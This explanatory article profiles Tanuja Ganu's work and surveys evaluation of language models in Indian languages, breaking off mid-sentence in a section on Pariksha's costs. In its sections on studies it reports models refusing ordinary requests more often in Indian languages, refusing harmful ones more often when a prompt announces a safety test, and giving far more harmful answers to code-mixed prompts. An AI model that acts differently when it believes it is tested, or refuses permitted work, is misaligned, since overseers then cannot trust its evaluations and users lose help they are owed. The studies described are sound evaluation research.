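# Tanuja Ganu on AI evaluation and safeguards for India and the Global South

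## 2020 to 2022: Ganu's work and her case for testing technology in the field

Tanuja Ganu is Director of Research Engineering at Microsoft Research India in Bengaluru. She works on AI for many languages, on models that interpret images as well as text, and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Some of this work reaches users in India and elsewhere in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania). For example, Shiksha copilot helps teachers in Indian government schools plan lessons. Ganu has made few public statements about how to test such systems or keep them from doing harm. An early one was a podcast interview in October 2020, and in June 2024 she argued on a Microsoft panel for revisiting the principles of responsible AI.

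After a master's degree in machine learning at the Indian Institute of Science, Ganu joined IBM Research in 2011 and co-invented nPlug, a device that sits between an appliance and the wall socket and moves the appliance's electricity use out of peak hours. MIT Technology Review (2014) put her on its list of innovators under 35. According to her Microsoft Research profile, she later co-founded DataGlen, whose software monitors renewable energy installations, and was its chief technology officer before she moved to Microsoft.

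### Passing in English, failing in Kannada

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Researchers compare LLMs using benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers also add safeguards to prevent or catch harmful output, such as safety training, content filters and human review. Responsible AI is a broader term for the principles and procedures meant to make AI systems fair, safe, reliable and accountable. A benchmark in English measures performance in English, and a safeguard tested only in English may not work in another language. About 80 percent of people worldwide do not speak English as their primary language, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025).

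The difficulty is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing models. Even a widely spoken language can be low-resource. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), Kalika Bali, a language technology researcher at Microsoft Research India, and her colleagues sorted the world's languages into six classes by their digital resources. They called the bottom class the "Left-Behinds" and thought it was probably impossible to bring those languages into the digital world.

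Kannada, the main language of the state around Bengaluru, has tens of millions of speakers and a long written tradition, but far less text online than English. In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a fairly basic skill, following instructions. Their prompts contain demands that a simple program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs or a required word. They gave each model the same 321 prompts in English and 14 Indian languages, after native speakers had checked the translations. GPT-5 met all the demands in 95.0 percent of the English prompts and 89.1 percent of the Kannada ones. The smaller GPT-5-mini fell from 91.9 to 72.9 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 81.6 to 39.2 percent. Developers have since released stronger models, but the pattern is a practical problem for schools and charities because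 the cheaper models had the largest drops.

A program that counts paragraphs cannot measure the quality of the Kannada in them, or account for the many Indians who type their languages in Latin letters. In Kannada, for example, "how are you?" becomes *neevu hegiddira*. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on putting 142 English exchanges into romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. One model, Qwen3.5-35B, returned the English answer unchanged in 19 of the 142 Kannada cases and 16 of the Telugu ones. Two widely used automatic measures compare the output with the English original, so a verbatim copy matches perfectly. The copied Telugu answers scored 1.000, while the model's genuine romanised Telugu averaged 0.67.

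A native speaker of Kannada gave Qwen's answers an average of 2.86 points out of 12. The study had only one rater per language, and the researchers had picked many of the 24 Kannada answers because they looked like failures, so the average should be read with some caution. GPT-5.5 behaved differently, returning no English copies and switching to Kannada script in only two answers.

Models are also weak on local knowledge, though they do not always score highest in English. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,471 questions about India, written from schoolbooks, exam guides and reference works. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 62.2 percent correctly in English, 66.9 percent in Hindi and 56.9 percent in Tamil. In English, it answered about half of the questions on Indian law correctly. *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tests how well models turn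 questions into database queries, found the more usual pattern, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring 6.5 points higher in English than its average across five Indian languages. The size of the gap, and occasionally its direction, therefore depends on the language, the task and the model, so someone has to measure it case by case.

### SCAI and the 2020 interview

Ganu came to the question of measurement through her work deploying technology. Microsoft Research India opened its centre for Societal Impact through Cloud and Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) in August 2019. Microsoft (2019) presented it as a way to move projects from the laboratory to large-scale use, together with universities, startups and non-governmental organisations. In Microsoft's *I believe Cloud and AI have immense potential to transform society*, Sriram Rajamani, then head of the laboratory, said that large-scale impact requires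 building relationships with governments, charities and investors, as well as research and technology.

Ganu led the centre and explained how it worked in *Evaluating and validating research that aspires to societal impact*, a 2020 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast. She introduced herself as an engineer by training and "not a full-time researcher", and said she was interested in taking an idea through to a test in real conditions.

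SCAI, she said, looked for five things in a project:

- a significant real-world problem, with potential to scale;
- interesting research challenges for the team;
- credible partners who know the field and can deploy and evaluate the technology;
- a rigorous plan for evaluating impact;
- a feasible path to "graduation", the point at which the project leaves SCAI, within two to three years.

Projects could graduate in several ways. 99DOTS, a Microsoft project that helps tuberculosis patients keep to their medication, became the basis of Everwell, an independent organisation. In other cases the team released its software openly so that charities and social enterprises could build on it.

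Rajamani said the centre looked for a real-world issue, high-quality people and "a meeting of minds" between them and Microsoft's staff. Only Ganu included an evaluation plan among the selection criteria. She recalled more than 150 responses to the first call for proposals, while Rajamani said there were 180, of which the centre chose four.

When the host asked how she defined success, Ganu said that no single set of metrics could apply to every project. She had just described HAMS, a smartphone system that watches the driver and the road, which was assessing dozens of driving-licence candidates a day in the city of Dehradun. She had also described a project that checked cheap air-pollution sensors for faults and another that helped people translate. A fair driving test, a reliable sensor and a good translation cannot be measured in the same unit. Ganu would instead ask of each project whether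 the technology supports people and helps solve the specific problem and, if so, how to amplify the effect.

This is sensible, but a team that chooses a new measure for each project can choose one that makes its results look good. Drawing up an evaluation plan at the start gives some protection, though Ganu did not say who would check the plan or what SCAI would do with a disappointing result, beyond feeding it back into research. She also gave no outcome figures. She described the feedback on the Dehradun deployment as "very encouraging".

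She had been more exact about the limits of her evidence six years earlier. In IBM Research's *The energy to innovate* (2014), she said that thousands of nPlugs had cut peak electricity demand by up to 45 percent in simulations, that her team had tried prototypes in real-life settings, and that large pilots were still to come. Much of SCAI's purpose was to get projects to the stage of large pilots.

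Cheap pollution sensors drift or break, and a city that relies on them may act on false readings, so the sensor project's software looks for faults in the sensors themselves. Ganu called this "monitoring the monitor". The same idea applies to language models. The automatic scores that Sharma and colleagues examined gave full marks to untranslated English, so they need checking too. Ganu did not draw that connection herself. She was speaking two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the only safety she discussed was road safety. Harmful output, content filters and fairness did not come up. The interview is good evidence of how she thought technology should be shown to be useful, but not of a position on AI safety.

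### Interactive Neural Machine Translation

Her language example was Interactive Neural Machine Translation (INMT), a project she credited to Bali and Monojit Choudhury. Ganu said that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but commercial translation tools serve only a small subset, "say 100", that have enough digital data to train a model. The others lack parallel text, meaning sentences that exist in both the source and target languages. INMT helps produce more of it by using a model that is not yet good enough to translate alone.

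The process starts with a small model, trained on whatever sentence pairs exist. A human translator opens a sentence and sees the model's rough translation. As the translator types, the model suggests a few possible next words, which the translator can accept with a keystroke or ignore. In a Microsoft article, Bali compared this to predictive text on a phone keyboard, except that it works across two languages. Each finished translation adds a human-approved sentence pair that engineers can use to train a better model, which should then make better suggestions.

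Santy, Dandapat and colleagues (2019), in *INMT*, described the change this requires in the model. An ordinary translation model chooses the next word, yₜ, according to its probability given the source sentence x and the words the model has already produced:

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

INMT puts the translator's words, y′, in place of the model's own:

p(yₜ | y′₁, …, y′ₜ₋₁, x)

When the translator departs from the draft, the model generates a new ending for the sentence based on what the translator has typed. In one translation from Hindi, the model first suggested a sentence beginning "Similarly". The translator chose "In the same way" instead, and the model continued from there. When it suggested the clumsy phrase "knowledge of knowledge", the translator picked another suggestion. The sentence took 10 keystrokes instead of the 60 needed to type it in full.

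Santy and colleagues estimated that suggestions would save around 30 percent of keystrokes across Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. The estimate came from a simulation that compared the fewest keystrokes possible with and without suggestions, so it leaves out the time a person spends reading and rejecting them. They had also trained their models on at least 100,000 sentence pairs per language, more than is usually available for the languages Ganu had in mind.

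She named three partners that were evaluating the tool. Pratham Books, a nonprofit publisher, wanted to translate children's stories into as many languages as possible. Translators Without Borders, which works in crisis relief, health and education, planned to try the tool for Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia. Microsoft's *Interactive Neural Machine Translation (INMT)* instead describes work with the charity on Congolese Swahili. CGNet Swara, a citizen journalism platform in central India, was using INMT to collect translations from Hindi into Gondi.

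Gondi is the best documented of these cases, thanks to Ganu's colleagues. Only about 2.7 million of the 11.3 million members of the Gond tribe speak the language, according to census figures in *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Diddee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked with CGNet Swara and other partners to collect about 60,000 translated sentences through workshops, a phone app and WhatsApp, and kept 26,240 after cleaning.

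One problem was that people rushed once the team began paying for each sentence sent over WhatsApp. Some of the most devoted translators, who would spend more than ten minutes on a sentence and ask their neighbours for the right word, withdrew when they saw others earn more for careless work. The team threw out nearly 12,000 sentences and went back to volunteers, though the payments would have looked like a success if it had only counted translations.

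Dialect was harder to fix. The sentences came from at least three dialects, and the resulting model didn't fully serve any of them. It also translated into Gondi much less well than from Gondi into Hindi. On BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a reference translation, comparable versions of the model scored 14.3 into Gondi and 30.9 into Hindi. Mehta and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the underlying model, whose earlier training data had included plenty of Hindi but no Gondi.

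Even so, the tool's suggestions were somewhat useful. In a small trial with 150 sentences, three Gondi speakers used an average of 3.66 of the 5.56 words it suggested per sentence. *INMT-Lite* (Diddee, Shukla and colleagues, 2024), which Ganu co-wrote, describes a follow-up with 18 native speakers and a version that runs on a phone without an internet connection. The participants translated with no help and with five kinds of assistance, then scored the results. Assistance reduced both time and typing, most clearly when the tool showed words for the whole sentence at once. Quality did not visibly suffer, though the researchers used a lenient test that treated scores within about 20 points of each other as equivalent.

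Both studies show the first half of the loop, in which a weak model helps people translate. Mehta and colleagues described the second half, in which those translations produce a better model, only as a hope. INMT-Lite also gives a reason for caution, because participants who started from a complete machine translation found fine corrections cumbersome and made fewer of them. Some of the next round of training data may therefore be the old model's wording, accepted by a Gondi speaker.

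## 2023: Measuring how language models perform beyond English

By early 2023, people were trying ChatGPT in many languages and reporting mixed results, but most large-scale testing was still in English. Ganu and eleven co-authors made an early attempt to test more languages in *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023). *MEGA* tested four generative models on 16 existing datasets in 70 languages from 21 language families. Sunayana Sitaram, Ganu's colleague at Microsoft Research India, led the work, according to Sitaram's Microsoft profile.

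The tasks included choosing the right ending for a story, spotting paraphrases, answering questions about a passage and summarising articles. Two datasets concerned responsible AI, one on recognising toxic comments and one on gender bias in machine translation. The generative models were GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, and BLOOMZ, an open model trained on 46 languages. The team compared them with older fine-tuned models, which had extra training on English examples of each task.

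Each prompt contained an instruction in English, a few solved examples (usually eight) and the test question. The team tried three ways of combining languages:

- monolingual, with the examples and the question in the language under test;
- cross-lingual, with English examples and the question in its own language;
- translate-test, with English examples and a question that Bing's translator had put into English.

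GPT-4 was generally the best generative model but trailed TULRv6, the strongest fine-tuned model, on most tasks. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, TULRv6 averaged 88.8 percent across languages, GPT-4 75.4, GPT-3.5-Turbo 62.1 and BLOOMZ 54.2. On XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, GPT-4 led with 89.7 percent to TULRv6's 82.2. The comparison was not quite even, because TULRv6 had trained on the tasks and GPT-4 was given only a handful of examples.

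The averages obscure large differences between languages. In XNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 76.2 percent of the time in English and 49.1 percent in Urdu. Since guessing would give about 33 percent, its advantage over chance in Urdu was little more than a third of its advantage in English. Translating the Urdu into English first raised the score to 54 percent, closing about 5 points of the 27-point gap.

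The experiment gave English an advantage because the team chose each prompt by how well it worked on English questions. Tuning prompts for every language would have cost too much. In a smaller check, tuning prompts for the language being tested raised the score in Haitian Creole but lowered it in Tamil, so it's hard to say how much the advantage mattered.

### Training data, tokenizers and leaked tests

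One likely cause of the gap is scarce training data. About 93 percent of GPT-3's training text was English. OpenAI had not published the language mix for its later models, so Ahuja and colleagues used GPT-3's as a stand-in. They found that languages with more text had higher scores on four of the tasks. On a paraphrase test, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 72.1 percent in French, which had roughly 3.5 billion tokens in GPT-3's data, and 67 percent in Japanese, which had roughly 214 million.

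Before a language model reads text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. Common English words are often a single token, but words in languages that were rare in the tokenizer's training text are split into fragments, sometimes smaller than a letter. The average number of tokens per word is called "fertility". For Tamil and Malayalam, the fertility of OpenAI's tokenizers was around 10. Customers pay by the token, so users of these languages pay more for the same sentence. Languages with higher fertility also tended to score lower on six tasks. However, scarce data and poor tokenization tend to occur together, and the team warned that neither factor's correlation with low scores proves it is the cause.

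The scores may be too high, because the test questions may have been in a model's training data. The team looked for signs of contamination by asking GPT-4 to fill in a description of each dataset, including its languages and format. It did so correctly for 8 of the 15 datasets they checked, including XNLI. They also looked at whether the questions could be read online and whether the dataset came out before September 2021, the training cut-off. This evidence is circumstantial, since a model can describe a dataset without having memorised the answers.

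Ahuja and colleagues concluded that the gap between English and other languages might be even larger than they had measured. This would be the case if leaked questions had raised scores in the other languages more than in English. If the English versions leaked more, the leaks would have exaggerated the gap.

### Why translating first helped, and what it loses

Translating a question into English lets a model work in the language in which it performs best. This improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's results by more than 30 percent in Burmese, Tamil and Telugu. Translation helped GPT-4 less often, but it still raised the model's score for choosing story endings in Burmese from 77.6 to 93.2 percent. It made little difference for languages with plenty of data.

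The method has drawbacks. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average on the paraphrase test fell from 70.0 to 67.2 percent with translation, perhaps because the task depends on small differences in wording that translation removes. The team did not use translation for most tasks that require a model to mark words in the original text, because the marks are hard to match between the original and the translation. Bing also supported only 29 of the languages in the summarisation dataset. Translating first helps least for languages such as Gondi that lack a good translator.

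Whether translation helps can also depend on how researchers score the answers. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Kumar, Balloli et al., 2023), which Ganu co-wrote, examined this with questions in 11 Indian languages. The usual score, F1, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. For a Kannada question about who had defeated Nepal in a war, the reference answer was a word for "English". "British" scored zero, and so did the reference word with a plural ending.

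To correct for this, the team had GPT-4 look for other valid answers and add them to the references. On the usual score, GPT-4 Turbo did better in the original language (0.51) than with translation (0.36). With the extra references, translation scored higher (0.80 to 0.71), so a developer relying on the usual score would probably have picked the wrong method.

An LLM judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a person, introduces its own errors. Native speakers checked 100 questions in six languages, and the usual score differed from theirs by an average of 25 percent. The extra references reduced this difference by 30 percent. Microsoft researchers later compared human and LLM judges on a larger scale in a project called Pariksha.

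### Choosing a method for each question

No single set-up worked best for every language, so Kumar and colleagues trained a system to choose one for each question. It picks from 60 combinations of three language models, five ways of prompting and four embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can find passages relevant to a question. The system predicts each combination's F1 score and uses the one with the highest.

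The system's headline gain was 10 to 15 percent over existing models. It is more useful to compare it with the best single combination applied to every question, which a sensible developer would otherwise use. On the Indian questions, the system scored 0.60 on the usual measure, while the best single combination scored 0.51. With the extra references, the system led by only 0.59 to 0.58.

The team also tested how well the system adapted to languages left out of its first round of training. It beat the best single combination by two points in Tamil and Telugu, but in Kannada it scored 0.44 against 0.45. The 46 percent Kannada score in the paper's discussion is for the system's top five choices, but a deployed system has to give one answer. Choosing a method for each question seems to help somewhat, though not enough to make up for a model that is weak in the language.

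MEGA also became part of a wider programme. Microsoft Research's *Project VeLLM*, short for "uniVersal Empowerment with LLMs", aimed to make language models useful in all languages and cultures. It had five research problems:

- multilingual language models;
- "Responsible AI and safety across languages and cultures";
- models that handle more than text;
- knowledge representation and grounding, which means tying answers to a chosen body of material;
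- cost.

Although the second item mentions "safety", the team described its focus there as defining and reducing bias. This work included a survey of the difficulties of extending fairness research beyond English. Ahuja and colleagues had also left most of this for later, writing that MEGA covered performance and, to some extent, gender bias. Microsoft Research has since concluded VeLLM, but colleagues on its *Project Gecko*, which develops AI assistants for farming and education, are evaluating VeLLM's platform as a template.

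### How far the gap has narrowed

MEGA's scores are out of date, because stronger models now do much better in Indian languages. Recent tests often show a gap of six to eight points between English and the larger Indian languages. The tests below use different tasks, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

| Source and task | Model | English | Other languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
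| Ahuja and colleagues, sentence inference | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.2 | Urdu 49.1 | 27.1 |
| *IndicDBBench*, database queries | GPT-5.4 Mini | not given | Average of five, not given | 6.1 |
| *IndicDBBench*, database queries | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8 | Average of five 44.3 | 6.5 |
| *IndicDBBench*, database queries | Gemma 3 27B | not given | Average of five, not given | 18.6 |

The gap is similar when the questions involve pictures. In *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), three models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 68.6 in English, 62.5 in Telugu and 61.5 in Hindi on matched questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored almost 26 points lower in Hindi than in English. On one of the five Hindi tasks, scores were higher in Hindi than in English.

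Less well-resourced languages remain a bigger problem. *IndicParam* (2025) tests general knowledge and grammar in low-resource Indian languages. Average scores were 58 percent for Gemini 2.5, 54.8 percent for GPT-5 and only 43.5 percent for Claude 4.5. Across 20 models, model size correlated more strongly with general knowledge (0.91) than with understanding of the language itself (0.73), so larger models alone may not be enough.

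Training a model specially for India has had mixed results. On the factual questions that Jain and colleagues wrote, the Indian model Sarvam 30B trailed Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B by 13.5 points in English and by 17.4 to 28.3 points in the Indian languages. The two models have different designs, so the gap does not show whether Indian training data helps. On database queries, the larger Sarvam 105B scored only 7.0 points lower across five Indian languages than in English, about the same drop as GPT-5.6 Luna.

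Some weaknesses appear only when people mix languages. Jayakumar and colleagues gave models instructions in an Indian language but asked for the answer in English. Many models either replied in the language of the instructions or replied in English but ignored a rule about capital letters. Google's Gemma models rarely made either mistake.

### What the tests still miss

These results cover the languages and tasks for which someone has written a test. Uppadhyay, Beniwal, Prashant Kodali and Sitaram (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets, in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. Microsoft calls the survey Vibhasha. It covers 219 languages according to the paper, or 220 according to Microsoft's project page. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract details from each benchmark's paper, then checked them by hand.

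They found that 82 of the languages appear in only one benchmark, so nobody can check those results against a second test. Languages with the most digital resources had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while low-resource languages typically had one to three. For the "Left-Behinds", the lowest of the resource classes that Bali and her colleagues defined in 2020, over half of the testing was translation or simple classification, and only about 1 percent concerned safety.

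Most of the material also began in English. Of all dataset-language pairs, 56 percent used translated content and 36 percent used content written in the language. A translated question can test whether a model understands Tamil without testing whether it knows anything about life in Tamil Nadu. Benchmarks written by local communities are better at testing local knowledge, but usually cover few languages. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks included demographic details about the people who labelled the data.

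The questions may also contain mistakes. In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues manually checked recent French and Telugu test sets and found several errors. Jain and colleagues discarded 20 to 25 percent of their AI-written questions after expert review, even though those questions had already passed a second automated check.

Contamination has become easier to detect since MEGA. Uppadhyay and colleagues used another AI model to write nine paraphrases of each question, then compared scores on the original and reworded versions. A model that does noticeably better on the original has probably memorised it. They found signs of memorisation in 67.9 percent of the model-language pairs they tested on PAWS-X, the paraphrase dataset that MEGA used. They found none on MILU, a newer benchmark built around Indian exams. The method isn't conclusive,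 partly because poor paraphrases in a low-resource language can make the results harder to interpret.

Developers report little of this when they release a model. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35 percent gave no multilingual benchmark results. Only four reported testing safety in more than one language: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other developers may have run such tests privately, but a school or charity choosing a model for Kannada speakers would have no published evidence that the model's safeguards work in Kannada.

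## June 2024: Her argument for wider responsible AI principles

On June 4, 2024, Ganu made her fullest public statement on safe deployment at a Microsoft Research Forum panel, *Generative AI for Global Impact*. Jacki O'Neill, who directs Microsoft's research lab in Nairobi, hosted the panel. The other speakers were Sunayana Sitaram, who had led MEGA, and Daniela Massiceti, who studies how well AI works for people with disabilities.

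Ganu began with products she considered successful, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers. She said the "natural next question" was how to bring the same benefits to people of every nationality and culture, including those with little money or access to technology. She saw four challenges.

The first was language and culture. She argued that generative AI should work across thousands of languages and preserve the cultural nuances of their speakers. She later gave the example of a Kannada lesson on balanced diets, which might mention ragi mudde, a local dish made from finger millet.

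Infrastructure and cost came second. Many people in the Global South would use AI mainly on a cheap phone with an unreliable connection and could not pay much for it.

Her third challenge was that people differ in literacy and may have disabilities. Massiceti's team had tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on pictures and descriptions from blind users. CLIP had trouble when people described an object by its material ("my leather bag") and did better when they described it by its colour. Massiceti said the team only knew to test this because its members had worked with blind people for years.

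Finally, Ganu wanted to revisit "responsible AI and safe deployment principles" for these more varied users, and to add equity, access and inclusion. She called this challenge "overarching", but did not say which existing principles were inadequate or how she would reword them. She seems to have meant that an AI system can fail people by being unusable as well as by being harmful. If so, a chatbot that is safe and helpful in English but refuses ordinary questions in Kannada would not meet her principles.

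### Her remedies

Ganu wanted developers to involve users from the design stage, especially people from marginalised communities. She also called for deployment with "the right safeguards" and feedback at every stage. One way to provide both is an expert in the loop, a qualified person who can check and override the system's output before others rely on it. Her team had therefore started Shiksha copilot with teachers and planned to reach students later.

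She also asked whether smaller language models, or combinations of models, could work better where infrastructure is poor. Much cultural knowledge is implicit and undocumented, so researchers would have to learn it from the communities. She wanted experts from several disciplines to work on these problems with users and policymakers.

These are reasonable goals, but Ganu did not propose a test for meeting them. She did not specify an acceptable failure rate for a safeguard, how many languages a developer should check, or who should decide that a system is ready. In 2020 she had made a rigorous evaluation plan a condition for taking on a project. On the panel, Sitaram, rather than Ganu, raised evaluation directly, saying that too few benchmarks had enough linguistic and cultural diversity, so "we don't even know how well these models work" for different languages and cultures.

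### How safeguards perform outside English

Ganu offered no evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate for the people she had in mind. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee later made that case in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026). Their short review draws on four studies from 2025, all with Banerjee as first author, so it is closer to one research group's argument than to an independent survey.

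Models gave harmful responses to about 9 percent of harmful requests in English, but to about 69 percent when the same requests mixed languages, such as Hindi and English, in a sentence. The rate exceeded 90 percent in some Arabic and Hindi cases. Mixing languages is normal in India, and the researchers found the same weakness in messages that people had written naturally.

Another of the four studies looked at cultural harm, such as dismissive descriptions of local customs. Small and medium-sized models that seemed safe on standard toxicity scores still gave answers that local reviewers considered insensitive or harmful. This finding is probably the best support for Ganu's view that the principles themselves need revisiting, because translating an English toxicity test would not have caught the problem. The review also found that factual corrections made to a model in English often did not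 carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

The review's claim about low-resource languages is based on *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), which tested four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. It used a new benchmark, XThreatBench, with 3,000 harmful prompts in 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. (The review describes 3,150 prompts in 10 languages, which fits MultiJail, an older benchmark the study also used.) GPT-4o classified the responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers then adjusted about 3 percent of each model's parameters, choosing those that mattered most for each language. This reduced unsafe responses in both high-resource and low-resource languages, so the weakness can be at least partly fixed without retraining the whole model.

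Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested more Indian languages and some larger models. They gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, on subjects such as caste, religion, health rumours and politics. A quarter of the prompts were harmless. GPT-4o judged 18.7 percent of the 60,000 responses unsafe, but the rate varied enormously by model:

| Model | Unsafe responses (%) |
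|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 49.5 |

The main finding was that a model's responses to the same prompt received the same label in every language only 12.8 percent of the time. This figure probably makes the models look more erratic than they are. One different label out of twelve counted as disagreement, and the four labels were "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" and "ambiguous". The guidelines also allowed an appropriate refusal to count as "safe", so two similar refusals could get different labels. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human reviewers only moderately well. All 60,000 responses were to prompts in South Asian languages, so the totals cannot show whether the models were safer in English.

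Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, did make that comparison. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 ordinary requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The results for English and Kannada show how much depends on the model:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, English (%) | Harmful requests refused, Kannada (%) | Ordinary requests refused, English (%) | Ordinary requests refused, Kannada (%) |
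|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9 | 93.0 | 1.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 | 65.8 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 77.9 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Gemma refused more harmful requests in Kannada than in English, while the other three models refused fewer. On average, the four models refused about 78 percent of harmful requests in English and 75 percent in the Indian languages.

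The difference on ordinary requests was more consistent. Every model refused more of them in each of the five Indian languages than in English, with an average of 6.9 percent across the Indian languages and 1.6 percent in English. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, because the ordinary requests were machine-translated, perhaps clumsily, and the LLM judge counted a response with no substantive help as a refusal. Still, the result supports Ganu's decision to consider access alongside safety. A developer who looked only at harmful requests would conclude that Gemma was safer in Kannada than in English, and miss that it refused about one in seven ordinary requests in Kannada.

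Garg and colleagues also found that models refused harmful requests more often when the prompt announced a safety evaluation. Refusal rates rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. Qwen3-32B's rate in Kannada rose from 63.8 to 88.9 percent. A good score before release may therefore overstate how well a safeguard works in use, which supports Ganu's recommendation to collect feedback during deployment.

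### Safety training that carries over

Some studies found that safety training in one language does help in others. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a small adjustment to a model's weights, based on how the model responds to harmful and harmless prompts. Adjustments made with either English or Arabic prompts led models to refuse more harmful requests in both languages, though the size of the effect varied by model.

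Results also varied in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), where some models had safety training only in high-resource languages. After this training, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful responses to 1.16 percent of requests on AdvBench-x, a multilingual test. Qwen3-8B did so for 5.88 percent of requests on the same test and 23.39 percent on MultiJail.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is more pessimistic. It examines how models represent harmful prompts internally and finds only a weak connection between prompts in low-resource languages and what the models learned about safety in English. The paper describes this evidence as correlational, so it does not establish that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

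Safety training can clearly transfer between languages, but whether it does seems to differ for each model and language, so a developer cannot assume that it has. This supports a more modest claim than the review's and makes Ganu's missing test more important.

IndicSafe also raises a safety concern about the smaller models that interest her. The two 7B models it tested were by far the least safe, though they were also older than most of the others, so size may not be the main reason. Still, a charity that picks a small model because it is cheap or runs on a phone may be giving up some safety, and would need to check.

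### Pariksha: asking people who speak the language

On the panel, Sitaram described Pariksha, a project that involved communities by employing workers from Karya, an Indian data company, to judge how well language models performed in the workers' own languages. Karya recruits in every Indian state, with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. Most of the workers who gave feedback had never dealt with an LLM's answers before.

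Published counts for the project differ. An earlier paper by Watts, Gumma and colleagues reports 29 models, 90,000 human judgements and 50,000 by LLMs. The later version, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024; last revised October 2024), reports 30 models, 90,990 human judgements and 30,330 by an LLM. The later figures are preferable, and the paper shows how they add up.

Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of 10 Indian languages. Five were about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Telugu question, for example, asked why the parents of girls traditionally pay for the first birth of a child. The questions were not translations, which avoids a common weakness of multilingual benchmarks. The team then collected judgements in two ways:

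- **Comparison:** a worker saw two anonymous answers to the same question and chose the better one or a tie. There were 21,690 comparisons.
- **Direct scoring:** a worker rated one answer from 0 to 5, with up to 2 points for language quality, 2 for doing what the question asked and 1 for avoiding made-up information. The 2,880 answers produced 8,640 ratings.

Together these make 30,330 items. Three workers judged each one, and GPT-4 judged them all once as the LLM judge.

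GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B generally performed best. Small models adapted for Indian languages usually beat the open models they were built on. The rankings are based on only 20 questions per language, so they are too rough to reliably separate models with similar scores.

### Where people and the LLM judge disagreed

Watts and colleagues measured agreement using Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On comparisons, the LLM judge, GPT-4, agreed with the workers almost as much (0.49) as they agreed with one another (0.54). On direct scoring, the workers agreed with one another at 0.49, but their agreement with GPT-4 fell to 0.31, and to 0.24 for the cultural questions.

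In Tamil, for example, workers who scored GPT-4's answers directly gave them an average of 2.00 out of 5, which put the model tenth of 14. That total was made up of 0.90 out of 2 for language, 0.65 out of 2 for the task and 0.45 out of 1 for accuracy. The LLM judge gave the same answers a perfect 5 and ranked GPT-4 joint first.

The judge was a version of GPT-4, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. Across languages, GPT-4 ranked an average of 1.4 places higher in comparisons when the LLM was judging. Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google's much weaker Gemma 7B gained 1.3 places. The judge was also bad at spotting invented information. When workers had found some in both answers, the judge still picked a winner 87 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for people.

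When comparing pairs of Tamil answers, by contrast, people and the LLM judge both ranked GPT-4 sixth. Comparing two answers seems easier for an LLM than deciding how good one answer is. But the judge still made large mistakes, such as ranking a Tamil version of Llama second when people had ranked it eighth.

### Dividing the work

The community evaluation by Karya's workers was cheap for a company that develops language models, which weakens the obvious objection that such evaluation costs too much. Workers earned 10 rupees per item, and each item took about five minutes. If that rate applied to every judgement, the total was about 910,000 rupees, or roughly $11,000, excluding training, software and the researchers' time. The evaluation took three weeks, according to Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input*.

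The difficulty is repeating it as new models come out. Pariksha compared every model with every other on all 20 questions, then repeated 10 percent of the comparisons with the answers swapped. For *N* models, the number of comparisons in one language is therefore:

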